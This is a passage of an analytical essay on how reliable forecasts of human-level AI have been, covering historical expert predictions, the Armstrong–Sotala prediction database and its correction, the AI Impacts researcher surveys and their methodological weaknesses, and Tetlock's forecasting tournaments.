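One objection to the stories about Wright and Rutherford is that people repeat them because the forecasts were wrong. Suppose experts say "fifty years away" about 200 inventions over a century, and ten arrive within five years. The experts were right 95% of the time that the invention wasn't close, but later generations hear only about the other ten cases. The anecdotes don't show how often experts say "fifty years away" when an invention is close or how often they say it when it isn't, and a listener would need both figures to calculate a likelihood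 ratio.

Experts who were too optimistic are just as easy to find. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40 years for one to beat the champion in a match. Simon also wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down many old forecasts for Open Philanthropy to read them in context, dates this prediction to 1960, though writers often give 1965. In the same passage Simon said that people would keep an advantage in some manual work, some kinds of problem solving and services that need face-to-face contact, so he was predicting something less dramatic than mass replacement. Even so, no machine in 1980 came close to what he said would be technically possible.

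The mathematician I. J. Good repeatedly revised his predictions about AI. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5. In 1962 his guess was 1978, and by 1970 he expected a machine far beyond any human intellect in about 1994, give or take ten years.

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton refused to forecast human-level AI more than five years ahead, but he made a much narrower prediction that turned out to be too early. He said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. Almost ten years later, hospitals still train and employ radiologists. Their job involves more than reading scans, so even if he had been right about the scans, hospitals might still have needed them.

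Some of the stories about optimists are doubtful too. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it. Muehlhauser found good reasons to distrust the article, which greatly exaggerated what a Stanford robot could do and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky later said he had shared the view of his colleague John McCarthy, who thought success would take between four and 400 years, a range so wide that it was almost impossible to prove wrong.

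### Ninety-five dated predictions

A systematic collection should be less vulnerable to this kind of selection. Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Two researchers had compiled it from a literature search for the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Ninety-five of the predictions estimated when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint of any range and, where the forecaster had given one, the year by which human-level AI was 50% likely.

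The predicted dates varied widely, and experts often differed by fifty years. The most common prediction was that AI would arrive in about twenty years. Dates 16 to 25 years ahead appeared in 21 of the 62 predictions that the paper counts as expert (34%) and 13 of the 33 non-expert ones (39%). The paper also found much the same pattern in 15 predictions whose dates had already passed. It concluded that AI experts showed no sign of being better than anyone else at predicting when AI would arrive.

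Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these fell within five years of the expected death. AI Impacts later found almost no correlation between a forecaster's age and how many years away they predicted AI to be.

The comparison with failed predictions is less damning than it sounds. Human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, so no prediction in the database could yet have come true, and every prediction with an earlier date had failed, whatever method was used to make it. The "failed" group consisted of predictions made early enough, and with short enough timelines, for their dates to have passed.

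### The mislabelled column

The finding about experts rested on a mistake. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), Katja Grace of AI Impacts points out that the published data had no column recording who was an expert. One column did record whether a prediction relied on "expert authority", and it had exactly 62 entries. That label covered experts who gave a date without reasons and laypeople who cited experts. Experts who offered a model or an argument were counted as non-experts. Five people, including Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were counted in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error.

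Armstrong then compared groups based on what the forecasters actually did. "AGI researchers" here are people working specifically on general intelligence.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in over 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ a lot, although some are very small. Armstrong still saw a tendency in every group but the last to predict AI in 10 to 25 years. The data never showed that experts know no more than anyone else, though many people still cite the original result as proof of this. The corrected figures don't show that experts know more, either, since people who expected AGI soon may have been more likely to work on it.

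AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* cleans up the data by removing duplicates, survey results and predictions that weren't really about general AI. With a few new predictions added, it contains 65. Armstrong's method could put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, though the speakers probably meant much the same thing. AI Impacts instead recorded the earliest year by which a statement implied that AI was more likely than not. For predictions made since 2000, the median was 2033 among AGI researchers, 2051 among other AI researchers and 2101 among people who were neither researchers nor futurists, though the last figure comes from only six people.

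Surveys gave dates for AI roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people, although the gap varied and one survey gave slightly earlier dates. People with exciting views may be more likely to announce them. If so, a reader who learns about AI timelines from quotations will think experts expect AI sooner than they do, even if every quotation is accurate.

### What Muehlhauser found in the originals

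Muehlhauser examined whether AI researchers had hyped their field so often that people should discount new forecasts. He concluded that the hype peaked from 1956 to about 1973, and that researchers became much more careful afterward. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that did one narrow professional task, and few people thought these would soon lead to human-level AI. Researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" in 1984, while investment was still high, to warn colleagues against promising too much.

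The database contains only three individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. The claim that experts have been saying "twenty years" since the 1950s is therefore hard to defend, because hardly any of them published a date during two of those decades. All three forecasts extrapolated the growth of computing power to the point where machines might match the brain, an approach Cotra developed much further decades later.

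Even in the optimistic years, not everyone in the field agreed with the forecasts of founders such as Simon and Minsky. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. Muehlhauser reports that 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years (the percentages add up to 101 because of rounding). The fifty years ended in 2022 without human-level AI, so the last group, which was also the largest, was right and the other 59% were too early.

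Muehlhauser also doubts that the database is a fair sample. Twenty-three of its forecasts came from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who had met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and five from the earliest AI scientists. He counts 29 others, but the correct figure is probably 19, since he gives the total as 65. MIRI, which commissioned the search, had close links to the futurists, and a search by people with different contacts might have found different forecasts.

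Muehlhauser thought the best early critic was an outsider, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued in a 1965 report that the methods of the day would not lead to human-level AI. Muehlhauser expected the report to be poor because Dreyfus's background was in the philosophy of Heidegger, but after reading it he judged it largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. He also noticed that AI researchers had barely answered Dreyfus, and had often misdescribed his arguments when they did. By Goldman's test of who responds to whom, a novice in 1965 could have had some reason to side with Dreyfus. But Muehlhauser admits he can't know whether he would have been persuaded at the time.

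### Yudkowsky's own record

Some people use a track record to decide how much to trust a particular person. Garfinkel (2022) did this for Yudkowsky in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. Yudkowsky had recently written as if AI were almost certain to kill everyone, and Garfinkel argued that readers should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of any other smart person who had thought about the subject for a long time.

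The clearest examples of Yudkowsky's mistaken predictions are old. By 1999, when he was about 20, he expected nanotechnology advanced enough to destroy humanity to arrive by 2010. In 2001 he apparently thought his own small team could build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, most likely around 2008 or 2010. He later explained why experts say "fifty years" too readily, but in these predictions he made the opposite mistake of expecting the technology too soon.

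Garfinkel also cites a 2008 debate in which Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement having a few deep insights and building an AI that could then rewrite itself. His opponent, the economist Robin Hanson, put more weight on computing power and data, and AI has since developed more as Hanson expected. But Hanson also praised an AI project that now looks like a dead end, which suggests that one could easily write a similar post about him.

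Garfinkel acknowledged that he had cherry-picked the examples. The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that a mixed record comes with working on new questions, and that most people with cleaner records have them because they never made a big claim. Yudkowsky had seen the importance of AI risk long before most people. Ngo thinks deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and that a history of original ideas matters more for this than well-judged probabilities. He suggested correcting Yudkowsky's numbers for overconfidence but still giving his outlook a lot of weight.

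Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, answered that the numbers matter a lot to someone who has to spend money. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of catastrophe at 99.99%. If that were right, work to stop a pandemic from wiping out humanity would matter in only one future in 10,000. On Shah's own estimate of less than 50%, it would matter in more than half of futures. Ngo would rather ask what actions make sense under each outlook and split resources between them. Shah thought this reasonable, but pointed out that someone still has to choose the split, and a track record is one of the few things to base it on.

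Reflecting later on the discussion, Garfinkel conceded that his main claim was "importantly under-supported". He had shown that Yudkowsky made some bad forecasts, but had not weighed them against Yudkowsky's long study of the subject. He said he should either have argued for the comparison or presented the post only as some evidence about reliability. He still thought the examples showed that Yudkowsky tended to make dramatic and overconfident predictions. He also warned against assuming that the first person to take an idea seriously will be the best judge of it, since people can be early because they are more confident than the evidence allows.

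He seems right to have conceded that much. Judging forecasters by their record is hard partly because only old forecasts of distant events have had time to fail, so the available record always dates from when the forecaster was younger. Garfinkel defended his use of old examples for this reason, and it is hard to see what else he could have used.

Success stories have the same selection problem. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews recalls people who staked their careers on AI when he thought it was a bad bet, including Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic. Staking a career on a technology is better evidence of sincerity than predicting a date, but articles about people who were right leave out those who staked their careers on technologies that failed.

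### Amodei's two-year window

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more recent forecast that will soon be tested. In a January 2025 essay on chip exports, he wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was most likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027.

By early October 2026, nine of those 24 months had passed. Most of the well-informed forecasts from this autumn imply that what Amodei predicted hasn't happened yet. Hassabis's date for AGI is more than a year away, and Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues give about even odds that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work in time for Amodei to be right. His forecast hasn't come true, but it looks more likely to than a sceptic would have expected in January 2025.

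Even at the end of 2027, people may disagree about whether Amodei's prediction came true. He named no test for "almost all things", and it isn't clear whether they include physical work. His "most likely" may also have been a mode, like the year in the title *AI 2027*. In that case, he might have given the window only a 30% chance, and a miss would be weak evidence against his judgment.

Suppose a listener in January 2025 thought Amodei was equally likely to have real insight or to be merely an optimist. She expected a forecast like his to come true 60% of the time if he had insight and 10% of the time if he didn't. If, by the end of 2027, AI passes a test she accepts, her probability that he had insight should rise from 50% to 86%. If AI doesn't pass, that probability should fall to 31%. She can learn this much from one result, provided that she settles on the test before she knows the outcome.

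### What an old miss can show about a new forecast

Every forecast that AGI would arrive before now has failed. These failures are evidence about the forecasters and their methods, but we can't infer from them when AGI will arrive, because the same forecasts are wrong whether it arrives in 2028 or 2100.

They are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they all concern one event. Imagine a forecaster who always says that AGI has an even chance of arriving in the next 20 years, and another who always says the next 100. If the yearly chance stays constant, the probability of fifty years without AGI is

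$$0.5^{50/20} \approx 0.18 \quad\text{for the first, and}\quad 0.5^{50/100} \approx 0.71 \quad\text{for the second.}$$

Fifty years without AGI should therefore quadruple a listener's trust in the second forecaster relative to the first. That is a substantial change, but it would be no larger if the first forecaster had published the same optimistic forecast every year, because the fifty failures would still count as one piece of evidence.

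The old record also matters less if the new forecast uses a different method. Unlike Simon and Good, today's forecasters have measurements of how quickly AI is taking on longer tasks, though they may still be wrong about what the measurements mean. A new forecast based on a feeling that the problem is nearly solved, or hopelessly hard, has much more in common with the old ones.

*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) looks at past forecasts of at least ten years in many fields and finds that little can be learned from them. Many were too vague to judge, and few stated how confident the forecaster was. There was usually no simple baseline to compare them with, so even a correct forecast might have been an easy one. These problems limit what anyone can conclude, good or bad, about experts in general.

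Old forecasts can still help a listener decide how wide a range to put around a new one. In 1959 Good predicted a useful artificial brain in about 20 years and allowed for an error of a factor of one and a half either way, which gave a range of about 13 to 30 years. Even if ChatGPT counts as such a brain, it took 63 years to arrive, more than three times his central guess. A factor of four would have covered the error. If someone says today that AGI is five years away, the same factor gives a range of 15 months to 20 years.

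## Surveys of AI researchers

People who choose to publish a date for AGI tend to name earlier dates than similar people who are surveyed. Surveyors can reduce this problem by deciding whom to ask. AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, and many claims about what "AI experts" believe come from these surveys. In the latest survey, researchers put what looks like the same event either 18 or 74 years away, depending on how AI Impacts worded the question.

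### Whom AI Impacts asks

AI Impacts surveys people who have recently published at leading AI conferences, rather than judging who is an expert. For the first survey, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), it contacted 1,634 authors from two conferences, and 352 replied. In 2022 it contacted a random half of the recent authors at the same two conferences.

The 2023 survey recruited from three more conferences and a journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that the team found 18,459 working email addresses and that 2,778 people answered. The team paid each respondent $50 for about 16 minutes' work. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people who worry about AI would not be especially likely to reply.

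AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) ("It is not only the tech companies' rebels who are afraid"), a Hungarian news report, 2,052 people replied to 19,874 invitations. AI Impacts kept 1,580 respondents after removing people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time. That must be a mistake, because the previous survey had over a thousand more respondents.

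| When they answered | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of full automation of labour by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| June to August 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

(Some of the dates for 2016 and 2022 differ by a year or two from those AI Impacts first published.)

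In giving dates for HLMI, respondents assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". They estimate when machines could do the work, whether or not anyone uses them for it. Someone who thinks a war or a long ban on AI research is fairly likely should expect HLMI later than these dates.

The 2042 date was nearly two years old when newspapers reported it, and the researchers who gave it had not seen any of the models that companies released in 2025 and 2026. The date moved five years earlier in the 14 months between the last two surveys. If it has kept moving at that rate, researchers would now say about 2034, but it could also have stayed the same, as it did for most of the six years before 2022.

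### From three answers to one date

AI Impacts asks half of its respondents in how many years HLMI will have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible (fixed-probability questions). It asks the other half for the chance that HLMI will be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years (fixed-year questions). Either way, each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability.

AI Impacts then fits a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's three points. If $F_i(t)$ is the probability that person $i$'s curve gives to HLMI arriving within $t$ years, the combined forecast of $n$ people is

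$$F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t)$$

This is a plain average of probabilities, and the published date is the year in which it reaches 50%.

For example, three imaginary researchers might each think HLMI has a constant yearly chance of arriving, which is one kind of gamma distribution, with medians of 5, 25 and 100 years. They would then give HLMI a 94%, 43% and 13% chance, respectively, of arriving within 20 years. Those chances average 50%, so the combined median is 20 years, although none of the three gave that as their own median.

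If the third researcher's median were 1,000 years instead of 100, the combined date would move only from 20 years to about 26. The average of the three medians would rise from 43 years to 343. The method therefore works well even when some respondents think HLMI will never arrive. In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts recorded "never" as 100 million years and found that the exact number made no difference to the results.

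### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts asks some respondents about HLMI and others about the "full automation of labour", meaning that for every occupation, machines could do the work better and more cheaply than people. Since occupations are made up of tasks, full automation should come no later than HLMI. But in 2016, researchers thought HLMI was 45 years away and full automation 122.

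This gap has appeared in all four surveys. It narrowed from 104 years in 2022 to 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024, as both dates moved closer to the present. Full automation was 2.7 times as far away as HLMI in 2016, 3.7 times in 2022, 3.9 times in 2023 and 4.1 times in 2024, so by that measure researchers' answers have become less consistent.

Eliezer Yudkowsky took the 2016 gap as a sign that AI Impacts had asked people for an estimate they could not make. Someone who had worked out when machines would match people at everything would give about the same date however the question was worded. In his view, most respondents had no date in mind and made one up to fit the wording.

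The people who forecast full automation had first said when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. They were therefore thinking about the hardest cases, while the group asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) may have been thinking about ordinary work. Grace and colleagues mention this as one possible cause of the gap between the two groups' forecasts, but say they don't know what explains it. They also point out that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue undisturbed.

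Thinking about hard cases could make a big difference, because "every" allows no exceptions. If ten difficult occupations each have a 90% chance of being automatable by 2050, and the chances are independent, there is only about a 35% chance that all ten will be. Someone who pictures a typical job may well overlook this.

The gap persisted in later surveys, but this doesn't help decide between the explanations because those surveys kept the same question order. AI Impacts could test whether the order causes the gap by asking some people about full automation without first asking them about individual occupations. If it does, their dates should be much closer to the HLMI dates.

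The reply can't explain a second framing effect, though. In 2023, people who answered the fixed-probability questions put HLMI 17 years away, while people who answered the fixed-year questions put it 34 years away. AI Impacts assigned people to the two groups at random, and both groups forecast HLMI. The published date of 2047 is a blend of about 2040 and 2057. The fixed-year questions also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022.

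I think the reply probably explains part of the gap between tasks and occupations, but Yudkowsky is still right about what the gap means. If a few minutes' thought about surgeons can add decades to a researcher's forecast, she didn't have a settled forecast to begin with. Even if the longer questions make people think harder, the headline date comes from people who had thought less. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* describes its combined date as "biasedly" leaving out the answers about full automation.

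Wording can have far larger effects. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates estimated the risk that AI would destroy humanity. Those who first saw the odds of some rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, gave estimates nearly a million times lower than those who did not. AI researchers may be less easily swayed because they work with numbers every day, but they are not necessarily immune.

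### What the combined date hides

The combined forecast from 2023 gives HLMI a 10% chance by 2027. The figure could be the same whether every researcher thought there was a 10% chance, or a tenth of them were sure it would happen and the rest were sure it wouldn't. A planner would respond differently to these two cases. In the first, the whole field thinks the risk is worth preparing for. In the second, she would want to ask the confident tenth what they know.

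AI Impacts also asked about the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) looks at the answers that 1,321 researchers gave to one version of this question in 2023. Their answers varied widely, with the middle 90% running from 0% to 70%. The median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so a journalist could truthfully report either figure as the typical view.

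With so many respondents, AI Impacts can measure the average precisely even when people hardly agree. The standard deviation of those answers was 23 percentage points. Dividing by the square root of 1,321 gives a standard error of 0.6 points, so the margin of error on the mean is only about 1.2 points either way. That margin describes how well the survey captured the average opinion and is not a range for the risk itself. Likewise, the margin of error on the HLMI forecast shrank between 2022 and 2023 because more people answered, and Grace and colleagues warn that the narrower margin does not mean researchers had come to agree.

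Medians can exaggerate a change. The median estimate of the chance of extinction doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but according to Portfolio the mean rose only about two points, to 18.3%. Many people answer such questions in round numbers. In 2023, 47% of researchers gave a figure of at least 10%, and once slightly more than half did, the median jumped from 5% to 10%.

The disagreement does not seem to reflect differences in expertise, which would have let a reader give more weight to those who know most. Neither time in the field nor citation count made a significant difference to a researcher's date for HLMI, although these comparisons involved only about 50 people in each group. Where researchers had been undergraduates mattered more, and those who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. It is hard to see why an undergraduate degree from Asia would give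 someone better evidence about timelines, and the difference may be one of general optimism about technology.

### The people who did not answer

About 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take part, and about 90% in 2024. Their answers could, in principle, have changed the result greatly. Suppose 15% of those invited responded, and 60% of the respondents expect high-level machine intelligence by 2050. The share among everyone invited would be 9% if none of the nonrespondents expected it by then, and 94% if all of them did.

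AI Impacts has looked for signs of nonresponse bias. In 2023 it looked up public information about 369 people who responded and 589 who did not. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and people who had studied in Asia were 84% as likely.

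These differences probably don't change the date much. Of those who forecast HLMI and said where they had studied, about 39% had studied in Asia. If Asian graduates had responded at the average rate, the figure would have been about 46%. Since they expect HLMI 11 years earlier, correcting for this would make the combined date less than a year earlier.

Surveyors can make this kind of correction only for things they can look up. Someone might ignore the invitation because he thinks forecasting AGI is pointless, and no public record would show that reason. For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts gave people who declined a link where they could explain why. Only 12 people used it, and two said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research.

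AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods gives good reasons to doubt the common suspicion that people who fear AI are more eager to respond and so distort the results. Of those who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the end, so few people can have quit in annoyance. Each question has fewer answers than the survey has respondents because AI Impacts randomly gives each person only some of the questions. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of very advanced AI had the same median estimate of the probability of extinction, 5%, as everyone else.

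Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI might arrive. AI Impacts reasonably takes this as evidence that enthusiasts did not dominate the survey, but it also means that more than 90% of the experts had not thought a great deal about the question.

The survey may also miss some of the people who know most. Portfolio reports that the 2024 survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts takes its names. This probably makes the survey's date later than it would otherwise be. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the companies. But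 *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Such a bias would remain even if everyone responded, because it comes from who enters the field.

### No box for "I don't know"

AI Impacts asks for numbers in its survey questions about dates. A researcher who believes that nobody can forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) can skip the question, answer in words, or make up a figure. AI Impacts usually removes answers given in words unless their meaning is clear, as with "never".

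Almost everyone who saw a question about dates in the 2023 survey answered with numbers. Grace and colleagues started with 17,793 answers to these questions and removed 116, less than 1%, because they lacked a numerical year or probability. They removed another 568 that were incomplete, some of which may have come from people who gave up.

Some experts decline to guess when the format lets them. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* ("Researchers are divided over the risk of a possible AI catastrophe") reports that three mathematics professors put the risk at 60 to 80%, others thought it was low, and a third group said far too little is known to estimate it. In its own format, AI Impacts would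 have pressed the third group for numbers and averaged them with the rest.

In a hypothetical survey of 100 researchers, 40 have studied the question and expect HLMI in about 15 years. The other 60 have no idea and type 50 because it is a round number, so the median answer is 50 years. If all 60 had been able to tick "don't know" and had done so, the median would have been about 15 years, and readers would also have learned that most respondents had no opinion. This second result would be more informative, whichever date turned out to be closer.

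Insisting on numbers has some merit, because people in a hurry might tick "don't know" when they know something useful. A respondent can also express ignorance in numbers, for example by giving HLMI a 10% chance within five years, 50% within 50 and 90% within 1,000. But a reader can't tell from such an answer whether the respondent thought hard and concluded that the range is wide, or never thought about it.

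Some answers do look hasty. In 2023, 206 people gave HLMI or some other milestone a lower chance of arriving by a later year than by an earlier one, which is impossible. AI Impacts removed those answers too, but it couldn't identify careless guesses that happened to be consistent, so those stayed in the average.

A simple remedy would be to keep the numerical forecasts and add a question about confidence. AI Impacts already asks some respondents how much thought they have given to the subject. It could also ask how far they expect their date to move after a day studying the arguments. If two people answer 2045, but one expects hardly any change and the other expects a shift of decades, their answers should not count equally.

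### Doubts about scaling

Some surveys cover how AGI might come about rather than when. In 2025, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, reported that about three quarters of the researchers it surveyed doubted that scaling up current methods would yield AGI. Sceptics often cite this as evidence that AGI is far away.

A researcher can doubt that current methods will lead to AGI and still expect someone to find better ones soon, so this doubt is weaker evidence that AGI is far off than it looks. Some researchers do hold both views, as shown by an October 2026 poll in which the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had published on AI. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare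 risc al AI* ("Researchers warn of AI's greatest risk"), 52.4% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, but 22.3% said it already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years.

Those last three groups add up to 66%. Adding the 52.4% who think AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough gives 118.4%, so at least 18% of the respondents must hold that view and also think AGI will be here within five years, if it isn't already. The poll is small, and its respondents may not be typical.

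It is also unclear what counts as scaling current methods. Suppose a company builds AGI by training a model in a new way, giving it a better memory and running it on ten times as many chips. One researcher would credit scaling, while another would say scaling had not been enough. Two people who expect the same future could therefore give opposite answers to the AAAI's question.

The AAAI result counts against forecasts that derive a date for AGI only from the growth in computing power. These forecasts depend on more of the same being enough, which most of the surveyed researchers doubted. The researchers know from their own work where present methods fail. They may still underestimate what scaling can do, but they have more evidence on this question than on the year AGI will arrive.

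### What a change between surveys shows

The surveys are most useful when compared with one another. AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical, so any bias from the wording should affect each survey in much the same way. The forecast for HLMI moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023, which is too large a change to put down to chance. The change doesn't depend on the type of question, since even the fixed-year group's 34 years in 2023 was shorter than the combined 37 years from 2022. It also didn't come from inviting people from more conferences, because respondents from the old and new conferences gave almost the same date.

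Researchers' opinions had barely moved between 2016 and 2022. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate survey from late 2019, which included both people who had answered in 2016 and new respondents. Their combined forecast for human-level machine intelligence was 2060, within a year of the dates from AI Impacts' 2016 and 2022 surveys. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and this and other advances that year probably changed many researchers' minds.

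It is unclear whether researchers were right to change their forecasts between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The expected date for full automation moved 48 years earlier. Both surveys also asked about 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, and the expected dates for these moved only one year earlier on average, with 11 moving later. If researchers had based their long-range forecasts on their views about particular tasks, the two sets of dates would probably have moved more closely together. They may instead have been revising a general impression of how fast AI was progressing.

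Between the 2016 and 2023 surveys, researchers' forecasts for HLMI moved 14 years earlier, even though their forecasts for 15 of the 18 original tasks moved later. The survey's design may explain part of the shift in the task forecasts. AI Impacts kept every task on the list even if machines could already do it, and respondents asked how many years a task will take can't give a negative number. But this can't explain the later forecasts for tasks that machines still could not do.

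A survey can also settle arguments about what researchers think. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, says people used to claim that nobody who works in AI worries about it destroying humanity. Hundreds of researchers give that outcome a 10% chance, which refutes the claim even if their estimates are poor. The answers again depend on what is asked. Portfolio mentions another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern. Someone can think a disaster has a 10% chance and still worry more about something else.

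In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace argues that governments have to guess about the future whenever they decide to regulate a technology or rush it forward, and that the guesses of thousands of fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. She doesn't claim that the forecasts are reliable, and recommends treating the dates as rough estimates. She thinks it is often better to respond to them with urgent, more careful analysis than to act on the exact numbers.

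## Forecasts that were scored

AI Impacts has collected thousands of dates for HLMI, but it can't yet tell which of its respondents are good at forecasting. To find out, someone has to ask people for probabilities, wait, and compare the answers with what happened. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about twenty years doing this with political experts.

### Foxes, hedgehogs and simple rules

Tetlock began in the mid-1980s by recruiting 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends for a living. Most of his questions had three possible outcomes: something would stay as it was, go up or go down. The experts gave each outcome a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. By 2003 he had more than 27,000 forecasts, and in 2005 he published the results as *Expert Political Judgment*.

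Tetlock compared the experts with rules that require no knowledge of politics. The experts did barely better, if at all, than giving each outcome a one in three chance, which he likened to a chimpanzee throwing darts. They did worse than simple rules that assumed recent trends would continue, and much worse than statistical models. Events that experts had called impossible happened about 15% of the time.

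The detailed results are a little more favorable to the experts than Kahneman and Klein's summary, because the experts beat undergraduates who had only a short briefing to go on. But they were no more accurate in their own specialty than outside it. Knowledge helped up to roughly the level of an attentive newspaper reader, and more of it added almost nothing.

Doctorates and long experience made little difference either. How people reasoned mattered more. Tetlock borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who know one big thing, and foxes, who know many small ones. Hedgehogs explained most events with a single theory and were confident in it. Foxes drew on several theories, noticed exceptions and changed their minds more readily, and their forecasts were clearly better. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range questions about their own subject, perhaps because knowing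 more gave them more ways to defend their theory.

A reader can look for these habits without understanding much AI. A forecaster who thinks computing power settles everything, or that language models can never lead to AGI, is reasoning like a hedgehog. Erdil was more of a fox when he gave only a 50% chance that his colleagues' kind of model captured most of what mattered. The distinction is a weak guide, because Tetlock's foxes were also less accurate than the statistical models, and nobody has tested whether foxes are better at forecasting AGI.

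### How far ahead superforecasters can see

Tetlock next tried to find people who could forecast better than his experts. *Asking Better Questions* (2023) describes the four-year tournament that he and the psychologist Barbara Mellers entered in 2011. IARPA, a research agency for American intelligence, set difficult questions about politics and economics. Tetlock and Mellers recruited volunteers, picked out the most accurate 2% as superforecasters, and put them in teams, and their entry won easily.

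The superforecasters were the top 2%, picked after the fact, so some of them were bound to have been lucky. But about 70% kept their status from one year to the next, which would be very unlikely if they had only been lucky. The claim that they also beat professional intelligence analysts is weaker, because part of their advantage came from how the project pooled its forecasts.

Most of the tournament's questions closed within a year. In Tetlock's earlier study, experts' accuracy had fallen close to chance by about five years ahead, and nobody has yet shown that superforecasters can do much better at that distance. In 2023 Tetlock and three colleagues scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. So people can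 sometimes forecast decades ahead, at least when things change slowly. AGI would be much harder to forecast, since most forecasters expect it to follow several years of rapid change.

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (March 2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to questions about existential risk. Feedback on accuracy comes too slowly, and it is hard to find near-term events that can stand in for the distant ones. That June, Tetlock and Karger started a tournament on these same questions.

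### Four months of arguing about extinction

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran until the end of October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or existential risk in general. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they debated 59 questions and typically spent dozens of hours on them.

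Everyone first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters and experts then discussed the questions in separate groups. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the members argued again and revised their forecasts. In the last round, they could also read another team's arguments.

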